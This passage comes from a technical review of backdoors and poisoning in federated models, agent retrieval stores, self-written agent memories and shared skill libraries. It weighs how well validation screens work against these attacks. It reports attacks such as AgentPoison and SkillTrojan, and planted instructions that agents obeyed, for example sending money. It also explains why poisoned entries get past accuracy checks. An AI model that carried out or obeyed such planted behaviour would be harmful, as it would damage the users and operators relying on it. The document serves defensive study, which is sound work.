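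The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. For comparison, it includes an ideal defence that removes every poisoned update.

| Backdoor | No defence | Ideal removal | FLShield, clusters | FLShield, one blend each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Airlines aircraft as trucks | 85.7% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| Green cars as birds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A pixel pattern taught in parts by several attackers | 66.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

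The first row is encouraging because FLShield did about as well as the ideal defence against the same edge-case backdoor that Wang and colleagues used. Measuring loss instead of accuracy seems essential. When Kabir and colleagues used the change in each class's accuracy, they could not tell malicious blends from honest ones in the pixel-pattern attack. BaFFLe succeeded using errors by class, but it faced a single attacker who replaced the whole model. FLShield's validators also use only 10 to 30 images per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by between 3 and 10 points, which can easily hide a small effect.

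Kabir and colleagues attribute the difference in loss to the attacker using part of the training data to teach the backdoor. This leaves fewer correct examples for the main task, so the attacker's model improves less on ordinary images. Attackers who used very few poisoned examples could pass the test, but their backdoor worked only about 3% of the time, even without a defence. This result comes from one attack on one dataset and does not rule out more efficient ways of planting a backdoor.

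FLShield requires participants to set aside 30% of their data for testing and to download and run other people's blends. The server drops the lower half of the ranking even in a round with no attackers. In a label-flipping test with 40% of participants malicious, this removed 9% to 13% of honest updates, though the final model was about as accurate as under ideal removal. Without the check on validators' reports, malicious validators reduced the share of poisoned updates caught from 100% to 10%. Kabir and colleagues designed the method for classifiers and consider it hard to extend to tasks such as generating text.

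### Activations inside the model

CrowdGuard looks for signs of a backdoor in how a model's neurons behave. Rieger and colleagues reason that an attacker can keep the predicted class the same on ordinary images but has to change the behaviour of some neurons to make the model respond to the trigger. Each participant runs every local model on its private data, records the output of every layer, and measures how far these outputs have moved from the shared model's, using the movement in its own model as a reference. The participant then uses statistical tests to find models that moved in an unusual way, removes the suspicious group, and repeats the tests until they flag no more models. The server combines the participants' votes and averages only the accepted models.

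In the main experiment, 20 participants with very uneven data trained on CIFAR-10, and 45% of them were malicious. CrowdGuard reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 0% and kept accuracy at 62%, the same as with no attack. Rieger and colleagues report that it identified every malicious model and accepted every honest one in nearly all their tests, including one with 49 attackers among 100 participants. The exception was the first round of training from scratch, when CrowdGuard could not tell malicious models from honest ones, but backdoors planted that early had no effect. These results are strong, but they come from two small image datasets and do not prove the general claim that a backdoor must disturb the inner layers on clean inputs.

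The method sends every participant's model to all the others, so privacy depends on running the checks inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average inside an enclave and 12.8 seconds on an ordinary graphics processor. That is short enough for a group of hospitals with their own computing centres, the kind of user Rieger and colleagues mainly have in mind. The method is harder to use on phones, because many cannot run such checks in an enclave and there may be millions of them. Using a random subset of participants as validators would reduce the work, but most of that subset might be malicious.

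### Backdoors that leave no side effect

BaFFLe, FLShield and CrowdGuard all detect side effects on clean data, but the backdoor in the linear model of Southwest aircraft has none, so the errors in each class and the loss stay the same. Where the conditions of Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 hold, a backdoor in a larger network can also leave every layer's output unchanged on clean examples. CrowdGuard would then find no change, however many clean images its validators used. It would also find no change in a word predictor whose backdoor was confined to the embeddings of a few rare words, if the test texts did not contain those words.

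Backdoors planted by ordinary training are probably rarely this clean, which would explain why FLShield caught the Southwest backdoor in practice. But its success against trained backdoors is weak evidence that it would catch a participant who writes the changes directly.

A few validators with triggered examples could still notice such a backdoor, but they would struggle to block it, because the rules that stop a few dishonest validators from blocking good updates also apply to them. Suppose 2% of participants have correctly labelled photographs of Southwest aircraft. The chance that at least five of BaFFLe's ten validators are among them is less than one in a million, and one or two votes to reject would not be enough. FLShield might discard a lone validator's report of a large rise in loss because it differs so much from the others.

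## Poisoned retrieval stores and agent memories

A backdoor planted in a federated model by ordinary training usually has some effect on clean inputs, which the better defences detect. A poisoned entry in a retrieval store may have no effect on clean inputs, because it affects only the tasks for which the agent fetches it.

### How similarity search keeps an entry out of the way

To find the saved requests closest to a new one, the system compares their vectors, the lists of numbers that the encoder produces. Its measure for a new request $q$ and a saved request $k$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $E(q)$ and $E(k)$:

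$$\text{similarity}(q,k) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. The system fetches the few saved requests with the highest values and uses them as worked examples. Language models tend to continue a pattern they have just read, so if the examples all answer a certain kind of request with a sudden stop, the model will probably answer the new request the same way.

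Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show how ordinary requests can fail to retrieve a poisoned entry. In this invented store for a driving agent, the coordinates stand for pedestrians, merging traffic and the trigger. The ordinary request has the vector $(0.9, 0.3, 0)$, and adding the trigger changes it to $(0.3, 0.1, 1)$.

| Saved entry | Vector | Similarity to the ordinary request | Similarity to the triggered request |
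|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | (1, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Merging traffic | (0, 1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Poisoned entry | (0.1, 0.1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.98 |

For an ordinary request, the poisoned entry ranks last, so an agent that retrieves two entries gets the two genuine ones. The language model then receives exactly the same input as it would if the poisoned entry did not exist, so its answer, confidence and internal activations are also the same, apart from the usual variation between attempts. Measuring loss or activations on clean tasks, as FLShield and CrowdGuard do for federated updates, would therefore reveal no more than measuring accuracy. When the request contains the trigger, the poisoned entry ranks first and the agent retrieves it.

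An operator can record which entries the test tasks fetch, and so identify those that passed the screen without being tested. But in a large store, most benign entries also go untested. If 250 test tasks fetch three entries each, they can reach at most 750, or about 3% of a store of 23,000. Rejecting every untested entry would remove the rare experiences that make the store useful.

### AgentPoison

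In AgentPoison, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker wants the agent to take a harmful action on triggered requests and to behave as before on all others. A validation screen tests only for the unchanged behaviour, so a successful attack will tend to pass.

The attacker must be able to add a few entries to the store. This is plausible if an outside company hosts it, or if it draws on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker also has a copy of an encoder, though not necessarily the agent's own, since the attack often carried over to other encoders. The attack requires no retraining, but the backdoor acts only if the trigger appears in a later request.

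Chen and colleagues achieve both goals through separation. When they plotted the vectors, triggered requests formed a tight cluster away from ordinary ones. A triggered request is therefore close to the poisoned entries whatever else it is about, while an ordinary request is closer to genuine entries. They tested this on three agents:

| Agent | Entries in the store | Poisoned entries | Planted action | Final effect |
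|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 past experiences | 20 | A sudden stop | The planned path strays too far from the correct one |
| Question answering | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | A planted step in the reasoning | A wrong or unhelpful answer |
| Health records | About 700 past experiences | 2 | A step that deletes a patient's data | A database command to delete |

Chen and colleagues put the share of poisoned entries below 0.1%. That is right for the driving agent (0.09%) and the question-answering agent (0.04%), but the share for the health agent is about 0.3% (2 in 700). The health agent normally starts with only four stored experiences. Chen and colleagues added 700 because almost every attack they tried succeeded against such a small store. With so few genuine entries, a poisoned one is easily among the closest matches to a query.

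The driving agent's poisoned entries were real experiences in which stopping had been correct. The researchers added the trigger to the request and left the action unchanged. A reviewer who checked whether each stored action suited its situation would have found nothing wrong.

#### The results as a screen would see them

Chen and colleagues ran each agent with two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and two kinds of retriever. A contrastive retriever is trained to place matching texts close together and others further apart, while an end-to-end retriever is trained jointly with the language model that uses its results. The table gives clean accuracy, in per cent, without and with the attack.

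| Model and retriever | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 91.6 → 91.1 | 66.7 → 65.7 | 73.0 → 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 92.7 → 92.0 | 59.6 → 57.6 | 71.6 → 74.8 |
| Llama 3, contrastive | 83.6 → 84.0 | 47.5 → 47.5 | 37.7 → 41.0 |
| Llama 3, end-to-end | 83.0 → 82.4 | 51.0 → 47.0 | 32.8 → 34.4 |

A screen that rejected any accuracy drop of more than 2 points would have admitted the poisoned entries in 11 of these 12 settings. The exception was question answering with Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever, where accuracy fell by 4 points. Even a screen that required accuracy to improve would have admitted them in four settings.

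The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 0.74 points, but this figure can be reproduced only by counting the settings where accuracy rose as zero change. With the gains included, the average change is close to zero. The health agent's gains of about 3 points are probably due to chance, since two poisoned entries have no obvious way to improve its accuracy. The test sets were small, with 250 driving scenes, 229 questions and 100 health-record requests. If accuracy can move by 3 points by chance, a 2-point threshold will also reject some harmless contributions.

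The same 2-point rule would have caught corpus poisoning, an earlier and cruder attack that Chen and colleagues compared with AgentPoison, in all 12 settings. Corpus poisoning disturbs retrieval for ordinary requests as well, and it lowered clean accuracy by between 2.5 and 11.5 points. With GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 86.8% in driving and from 66.7% to 55.6% in question answering. An accuracy screen can therefore catch bad entries in a retrieval store if ordinary requests fetch them.

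#### Three different success rates

The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate of more than 80%, but that rate covers only retrieval. On average, 81.2% of triggered requests retrieved only poisoned entries, and in those cases the agent produced the planted action 59.4% of the time. The final harmful effect occurred on 62.6% of triggered requests, the figure closest to an ordinary attack success rate.

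Multiplying the first two rates gives 48%, which is less than the rate of final effects, so some of those effects must have occurred without a successful retrieval followed by the planted step. The gap is widest for the health agent with Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever. That agent produced the planted step after only 7.7% of successful retrievals, yet issued the deletion command on 68.9% of triggered requests.

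For question answering, the failure rate on triggered questions is also a poor measure of the backdoor's effect, because the agent often answers wrongly without an attack. With GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever, it failed on 33.3% of clean questions before the attack and on 58.6% of triggered questions after it. Across the four settings, the agent failed on 59% to 73% of triggered questions, a substantial increase of 20 to 30 percentage points over its ordinary failure rate.

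In a further test with a single poisoned entry, Chen and colleagues measured an average retrieval rate of 62%, and clean accuracy stayed at 90% or higher.

AgentPoison works best if the store keeps an entry as the attacker wrote it. Many newer memory systems use a language model to select what seems worth keeping and rewrite it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) delivered AgentPoison's entries through conversation. They measured success rates of 43% to 72% in a plain store, but at most 31% in three systems that rewrite entries. Their own attack on such systems left clean accuracy within 4 points of its normal level.

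### Memories that agents write themselves

An attacker may not need access to the store if the agent writes its own memories. Agents read emails, documents and web pages, and a memory system may save part of what they read. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks planted instructions from a single observation into memory and through later sessions.

Each run is a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The agent fetches material from memory before each task, and afterwards the memory system processes a record of the session, including everything the agent's tools returned. The attacker's only action is to add an instruction to one tool result, usually in the first task. The instruction is to carry out a fixed behaviour, such as sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. Every later task starts with an empty context, so the instruction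 can affect it only through memory.

This is a looser kind of backdoor than AgentPoison's because it has no secret trigger. The behaviour depends on whether a later task resembles the stored instruction closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and whether the model then follows it. The table covers 93 runs of 3 to 35 tasks, all of one type, with GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Memory system | What a later task receives | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that fetched it | Later tasks on which the agent obeyed | Runs with at least one such task |
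|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on past sessions and linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | Facts about how people and things are related | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | A short core memory and search results | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted from sessions | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | Extracted facts and the sessions behind them | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

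Four of the systems nearly always stored the instruction in some form. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because extracting short facts from a session tends to leave instructions out. The systems differed more in what they fetched. In one banking run, Graphiti had saved the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned to the agent did not include it. Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the session it came from and return both to the agent. A check of only the facts found by the search would miss an instruction that arrived this way.

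A-MEM and Memora retrieved the instruction most often, and their agents obeyed it on the most later tasks. This fits the finding in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. Recalling a lot of past experience is useful, but it also seems to contribute to this vulnerability.

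The agent usually did not follow the instruction even when the memory system fetched it. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent obeyed on about a quarter of the tasks where the instruction was fetched in four of the systems, and on 14% in Mem0. Yang and colleagues also tested instructions refined for each memory system, which reached more later tasks in all five. When they tested one of these with another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the instruction on every later task, but the agent obeyed on only 15%.

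#### Copies of the instruction

A stored instruction can spread within the memory. Once an agent has fetched it and acted on it, the session record also contains it, and the memory system may save it again in a new entry. Yang and colleagues separated tasks that fetched only the original entries from those that fetched later copies. In the runs in the table, the second group made up 18% to 40% of the tasks that fetched the instruction, depending on the memory system.

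An operator who finds and deletes the original entry may therefore leave working copies behind. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating an instruction across several entries can also make it look like an established requirement. This has no close equivalent in a poisoned federated model, because honest participants' training tends to weaken the backdoor over time.

#### Competition from ordinary memories

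The agents in the table began with empty memories, which makes the attack easier. Yang and colleagues also ran 31 longer series that mixed all four types of task. They ran each series once from an empty memory and once after the system had stored about 48 harmless conversations containing roughly 500 messages. The earlier conversations reduced both retrieval and obedience in every system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that fetched the instruction, empty → filled memory | Later tasks on which the agent obeyed, empty → filled memory |
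|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% |

Letta had the highest rate of obedience with an empty memory and the lowest with a filled one. Its core memory is always in context, so an instruction stored there can affect any task. Yang and colleagues think existing memories may influence what the system promotes to core memory and how it summarises it. A memory system that looks safe or unsafe in a short test may therefore behave quite differently after months of use.

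Low rates per task can still add up over a run. With Memora and a filled memory, the agent obeyed on only 5.3% of later tasks, but it obeyed at least once in 45% of runs.

In the runs with filled memories, poisoning reduced task success only slightly on average, because an agent can complete the user's task and also send the money. A test that recorded the agent's actions would be much more likely to detect the attack. If the behaviour occurs on 5.3% of tasks independently, the earlier $3/q$ rule gives about 57 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. That is practical, unlike the millions of tasks that a rare secret trigger might require, but the test must start from the agent's real memory, not a clean copy.

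After each series, Yang and colleagues asked a question about the old, harmless conversations. As a side effect, the poisoning made agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 answer less accurately, while those using Letta and Memora showed no significant change. A screen that tested recall as well as new tasks might detect this decline, but it would not identify the cause, and a short test could easily miss the decline.

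### Genuine experiences that mislead

In these experiments, a reviewer could in principle find the planted instruction by reading through the memory. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that go wrong even though every experience behind them is genuine. Its agents turn a handful of experiences into a written rule of at most 120 words. On later tasks, the agent sees the rule but not the experiences.

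The benchmark has 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version of the memory. Some cases use fabricated records or a bad rule written straight into memory. The rest use only genuine experiences and change either the situations they cover, which of them the system keeps, or the order in which it processes them.

In a customer support example of a change in coverage, a system raises an alert when two tickets look like duplicates. In the stored experiences, both tickets came from the same verified account and had the same order number, and merging them worked well. A sound rule would be to merge tickets when both details match, and otherwise to keep them apart and ask for proof of identity. The misleading memory contains only the instruction to merge the tickets when an alert appears. Later, two customers with the same display name but different orders set off an alert, and the agent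 merges their tickets.

Selection can have the same effect. On average, the system has nine experiences to choose from and keeps four. In one case, an operator must decide what to do when a new software release fails its health check. Restarting the service is reasonable if the release is a trial that no customers are using, but otherwise the operator should return to the previous version. Depending on which four of the same nine experiences the system keeps, it can produce a rule that includes this distinction or a rule to restart the service every time.

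In one case about backups, the order of an agent's past experiences changed its rule. A backup job has reported failure, but a new backup exists that nobody has checked, and the storage has room for only one. Checking the existing backup worked in three past experiences, and running the job again worked in three others. Checking is the right choice because the stated aim is to avoid losing a usable backup. The agent's rule was to check when the three experiences about checking came last, but to run the job again when they came first.

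Pan and colleagues tested six models. They counted only tasks that a model answered correctly both without memory and with the clean memory, then measured how often the poisoned memory led the model to take the wrong action the attacker wanted. The table gives these attack success rates for multiple-choice tasks.

| Model | Fabricated records | Coverage | Selection | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
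| GLM-5.2 | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% |

All six models were vulnerable to all three changes. Fabricated records misled Claude Sonnet 5 far less often than genuine ones did, though the columns use different cases and cannot be compared exactly. Rates were broadly similar when the models answered in their own words. These rates apply once an attacker has arranged the experiences, and Pan and colleagues did not measure how hard that would be in a deployed system. They did show that someone who controls only when events finish can determine what a memory learns, without touching the memory, if it keeps only the most recent successes or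 processes them as they arrive.

#### Why an accuracy test can pass these memories

A rule that is too broad works well in the situations it came from. With the misleading coverage, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the right action on 99.4% of tasks inside the original conditions and 26.7% of tasks outside them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% and 52.0%. As in any backdoor, the planted behaviour appears only under a certain condition, but here the condition is a type of situation rather than a secret phrase.

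If 1 task in 100 falls outside the original conditions, DeepSeek's fall from 100% to 26.7% on those tasks lowers its overall accuracy by about 0.7 points. A validation set drawn from the same routine work as the experiences may contain no such tasks. Validation might then favor the bad rule, since a short rule to always answer "merge" is easy to apply and correct on every task in the set.

Defenders have an advantage here over those facing a secret trigger because they can read the rule. A tester who sees "merge the tickets when an alert appears" can consider when merging would be wrong and test those situations. This requires some knowledge of the work, but much less guessing than choosing rare photographs to test an image classifier.

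#### How the memory combines experiences

Some of these failures depend on how the memory system is built. When Pan and colleagues gave the models all the available experiences instead of the misleading selection, DeepSeek chose the right action on 96.2% of tasks, up from 28.8%, and Claude on 93.7%, up from 47.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the models also had more experiences to learn from, but it suggests that discarding experiences to save space makes the system less secure.

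The effect of order depends even more on the design. In the main experiments, the system updated its rule after each experience. Pan and colleagues compared this with three other methods, using only tasks that counted under all four.

| How the system updates its rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts it after each experience | 53.7% | 33.5% |
| Rewrites it from all experiences so far | 52.3% | 14.2% |
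| Gives more weight to recent experiences | 99.3% | 58.0% |
| Considers all experiences together at the end | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Considering all the experiences together almost removed the problem, but these histories contained only about six experiences. Pan and colleagues did not test whether the method remains practical or accurate with longer histories. A memory that keeps experiences separate also avoids the problem. In all 209 cases tested on such a memory, changing the order in which experiences arrived did not affect what the agent fetched or did. Fabricated records still worked against it 50.2% of the time.

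Inspecting records one at a time helped very little. On DeepSeek, a keyword filter changed none of the success rates, and a language-model check of whether each record was fit to store lowered the average across all five types of poisoning only from 58.8% to 57.5%. Most of the records were true and contained no suspicious instructions, so these checks had little to detect. A defence adapted from A-MemGuard, which compares the conclusions that different records support, reduced the success rate of misleading order from 56.8% to 21.4%. But it left the rate for misleading coverage at 66.1%, and in those cases it set aside 46% of the records in clean histories and only 18% in poisoned ones. Honest records from varied situations often support different actions, so this comparison can flag them more often than a misleading set whose records all agree.

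## Shared skills admitted by a performance test

A misleading memory usually affects one agent, or the few that share a memory store. A skill library can spread the same mistake to every user's agent, so some systems test a new version of a skill before distributing it. SkillClaw, a system by Ma and colleagues that pools many users' experience, runs these tests every night.

### From one day's sessions to the next day's skills

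SkillClaw records each user session in full, including the request, every tool call, every tool result and the final answer. The steps in between matter because a mistake there can ruin a task without showing in the answer. SkillClaw then groups the sessions by the skills they used. If a skill worked for some users and failed for others, comparing their sessions helps show where the skill breaks.

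The central agent reads each group and decides whether to revise the skill, write a new one or change nothing. It tries to keep what worked in the successful sessions and change only what seems to have caused the failures.

A revised skill then has to beat the existing one. Overnight, the system picks relevant tasks from that day's sessions and runs them with both versions, using real tools on users' idle machines. A language model compares whether the tasks succeeded and how stable the runs were. If the new version did better, every agent receives it the next day. Otherwise the system keeps the old version.

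Ma and colleagues tested this over six days with eight simulated users, whose tasks included summarising messages and searching for academic papers. One model, Qwen3-Max, carried out the tasks, revised the skills and judged the results. In the four task categories reported, the system proposed new or revised skills 19 times and accepted them six times. One accepted skill was an instruction to confirm that a file exists before reading it. The average score in each category rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. In a separate small test, the score for saving a report rose from 28% to 100% after one revision added instructions specific to the agent's environment.

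### What the promise of no degradation covers

Ma and colleagues conclude that the deployed pool "does not degrade over time" because only improvements enter it. That is true only of each night's measured scores on that night's tasks.

Suppose a skill handles invoices and refunds and gets 80% of each right. Monday's sessions are all about invoices, so a revision that gets 85% of invoices right but only 70% of refunds replaces the original that night. Tuesday's sessions are all about refunds, so a second revision that gets 75% of both right replaces the first. Each decision was correct on that night's tasks, but the skill is now worse at both jobs than it was on Monday morning. The first revision would have lost to the original on a fixed validation set with equal numbers of invoices and refunds, where it averages 77.5% and the original averages 80%.

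Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. In SkillClaw's search and retrieval category, the score rose from 30.0% to 34.6% on the fourth day, and in the safety category it rose from 24% to 32% on the fifth. On the night before each rise, the system had no new skill to test; it retested the existing pool and got a higher result. Both rises, including the safety category's whole gain, are therefore probably due to variation between runs. The daily scores also appear to carry forward the best result so far, in which case they could not have fallen.

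The nightly tasks are not strictly a trusted validation set either. They come from the same sessions as the revisions, so anyone who contributes experience also influences the test. The test also relies on a model's judgement instead of known answers. The comparison would probably miss a rare trigger, or harm done alongside a correct answer.

There is some direct evidence that skills can pass tests and still lose earlier abilities. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents learn from simulated trading and tested them on separate episodes after each update. One method, SkillOpt, normally keeps a revised skill only if it scores higher on validation tasks. SkillOpt did better than an agent that never learned when the new episodes resembled the training ones, but worse when conditions changed. After three updates on unrelated kinds of task, it also had the largest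 average loss on the first kind, at 1.45 in the benchmark's units, compared with 0.93 for the agent that never learned. Its performance did not fall more often than that agent's, but it fell further.

### Why libraries need a screen anyway

Skill libraries can deteriorate badly with no attacker involved. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026) wrote skills as small programs that monitor an agent and intervene at certain points, for instance to make it read a source before giving its final answer. They let the library grow during training, with different checks on new skills, and tested the agent on questions that required web searches.

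| How the library grew | Average score |
|---|---|
| New skills, both checks | 60.3% |
| No new skills | 59.3% |
| New skills, only a check that the program runs | 48.8% |
| New skills, only a review by a teacher model | 47.2% |
| New skills, no checks | 36.3% |

Adding skills without checks lowered the score by 23 points compared with adding none. With either check alone, the agent still scored lower than it did with no added skills. Using both checks raised the score only one point above that baseline, so in this experiment the filter helped mainly by preventing damage. The first check established that a program ran and returned a usable result, and the second rated it on five qualities, with usefulness in validation counting for 15% of the total. Because this was not a plain accuracy test, the result supports filtering in general more than it supports this report's simple validation screen.

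Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EVOGUARD*, measured the effect of individual revisions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding and heating objects. A model rewrote a skill after each task, and the researchers scored every version on separate tasks. Of 1,137 rewrites, 42.2% scored lower than the version they came from, 50.0% scored higher and the rest tied. Many of the small differences may be due to chance, but 7.7% of the rewrites lost at least 10 points. A model trained to write better skills did little better, with 40.0% of its 900 rewrites scoring lower. One likely reason for the lower scores is that each rewrite draws on a single task. A failed search in one room can produce a rule about that room, which is useless or misleading elsewhere.

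Testing every rewrite would catch many of these failures, but comparing two versions on 50 tasks takes 100 runs to decide on a change prompted by one task. Ma and colleagues accept the extra computation in exchange for more stable performance, and they spread it over idle machines at night. An agent that revises its skill after every task may not be able to do that many runs, so some methods have no performance test. *EVOGUARD* names SkillRise as one that carries a skill from task to task without checking individual updates, while SkillOpt and EvoSkill test each update on held-out tasks.

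EvoGuard's own solution is to do the testing in advance. The researchers scored a large pool of skills once, then trained a model to predict, from text alone, which of two skills would perform better. In use, the model accepted about 43% of rewrites. Average success on ALFWorld was 56.5%, compared with 45.5% when the agent adopted every rewrite and 36.7% when it had no skills. An untrained model that read the same texts did no better than adopting everything. The experiments did not include backdoors. Since the training labels came from task success, there is no obvious reason the selector would reject a skill that performs well but does something harmful under a rare condition.

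Even when updates are not malicious, a screen can predict later performance poorly. In the trading benchmark, Lin and colleagues compared a permissive acceptance rule with one that required improvement and checked for regressions. The stricter rule cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed better candidates 16.5% of the time. Under both rules, validation agreed with the held-out results only about 56% of the time. The stricter rule made the agent more stable mainly by accepting fewer updates.

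### A backdoored skill can raise the score

People will install a backdoored skill only if it is useful, and its usefulness can help it pass a test. In *SkillTrojan*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built backdoored versions of popular skills from a public marketplace. In their main experiment, agents used such skills to answer questions from a database of hospital records. If a request contained the trigger, the skill ran the attacker's program in the background. By design, the user still received the answer the ordinary skill would have given.

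The table shows clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which here counts runs of the attacker's program. The paper's "non-attack" baseline is an agent with no skills installed. For four models, Feng and colleagues also tested the same skills without the backdoor.

| Model | No skills | Clean skills | Backdoored skills | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 84.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% | 62.1% |
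| Qwen3-Coder | 71.5% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 64.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 76.0% | 85.5% | 81.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | – | 68.5% | 54.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | – | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | – | 90.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.7% | – | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | – | 89.3% | 97.2% |

On seven of the nine models, installing the backdoored skills raised clean accuracy. Even a screen that required skills to improve accuracy would have admitted them on those seven. GPT-5.2 had both the largest gain, 16.3 points, and the highest attack success rate. The gains presumably come from the useful part of the skills, since the clean versions produced even higher accuracy on all four models where the comparison is available.

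On all four models, the backdoored skills scored between 1.9 and 6.0 points below their clean versions. If the drop is real, a test like SkillClaw's, which compares a revised skill with the one it would replace, might reject a backdoor introduced in a revision. The evidence is thin, because all four models would show a drop by chance about one time in 16. And when a skill is entirely new, the operator has no clean version to compare it with.

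The attack also worked on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software and unit tests check the result. On three models, clean accuracy with the backdoored skills was within one percentage point of the no-skill baseline, and the attack success rate was between 64% and 93%.

Feng and colleagues then raised the share of triggered requests from 10% to 50% with GPT-4o-mini, and clean accuracy stayed near 68.5%. This is unsurprising, because the skill carries nothing over from one request to the next. They conclude that spot checks on mostly clean work are unlikely to expose the backdoor. Spot checks on triggered work would probably miss it too if they scored only the answers.

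### Backdoors that agents write into their own skills

Systems that distil skills from experience can write a backdoor into a skill without anyone tampering with the skill file. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in SkillOpt. The attacker in the study contributes some of the training tasks, with false reference answers.

In the main experiment, the agent answered trivia questions, and the planted behaviour was to give a fixed phrase instead of the right answer. All 100 validation questions were clean. In each of three runs, the final skill produced the phrase on all 200 triggered test questions and on none of the 200 clean ones. One run also included a matching skill trained without an attack, which answered 171 of 200 clean questions correctly, compared with 169 for the backdoored skill. That difference is well within the variation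 that any such test would show.

The skill was improving by the optimiser's measure. In a separate evaluation, the starting skill got 156 of 200 clean questions right and the final backdoored skill got 174. When Koh and colleagues deleted the backdoor's rule, the planted phrase disappeared and the clean score stayed at 174, so the screen could not have detected the rule using clean questions. A triggered question would have revealed it immediately, because this backdoor, unlike the one in SkillTrojan, makes the answer wrong.

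A rule with no effect on clean questions can pass a screen that requires improvement because SkillOpt tests several edits together. Koh and colleagues showed this on 40 questions, evaluating each version of the skill ten times.

| Version of the skill | Average score | Evaluations passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | 17.0% | 3 of 10 |
| With the backdoor rule | 17.0% | 3 of 10 |
| With a useful edit | 37.3% | 10 of 10 |
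| With both | 37.8% | 10 of 10 |

The candidate passed the test because of its useful edit, and the backdoor was admitted with it. Koh and colleagues suggest testing a candidate with each edit left out in turn, although they have not evaluated this as a defence. This would show that the backdoor rule adds almost nothing to performance, so an operator who required every edit to improve performance could drop it. The operator would need many more runs, partly because small tests are noisy. Here, the unchanged starting skill passed three times out of ten.

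The experiments also show why the contributor should not control the validation set. With a smaller training set and clean validation answers, the backdoor rule appeared in candidate skills but was never adopted. When 5%, 10% or 20% of the validation answers were also false, the rule was adopted and remained. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiments do not establish how much control an attacker would need.

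The same kind of attack failed when the agent edited spreadsheets. None of the three runs kept the exact rule, and the final skills never produced the planted change in 120 triggered tests. SkillOpt tries to turn specific observations into general lessons and allows only a few edits at a time, and both behaviours hindered the attack. Koh and colleagues caution that neither was designed as a defence. The preference for general lessons can also remove legitimate specific rules.

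#### Poisoning through ordinary use

Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) found in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* that users' requests can be enough to create such a rule. They attacked SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, a method that merges lessons from many task records. The figures below are averages over trivia, office documents and spreadsheets.

| System | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
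|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | 47.2% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| Trace2Skill | 50.6% | 45.6% | 51.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by 3.3 and 5.0 points, or six and nine correct answers out of 180 clean tests each. The standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so an operator would need a much larger test to reliably tell these drops from chance. Luo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task correctly, so a test that checks only answers would count every successful attack as a pass. SkillOpt's validation did not prevent the attack, but the two systems differ in too many ways to show how much the validation helped.

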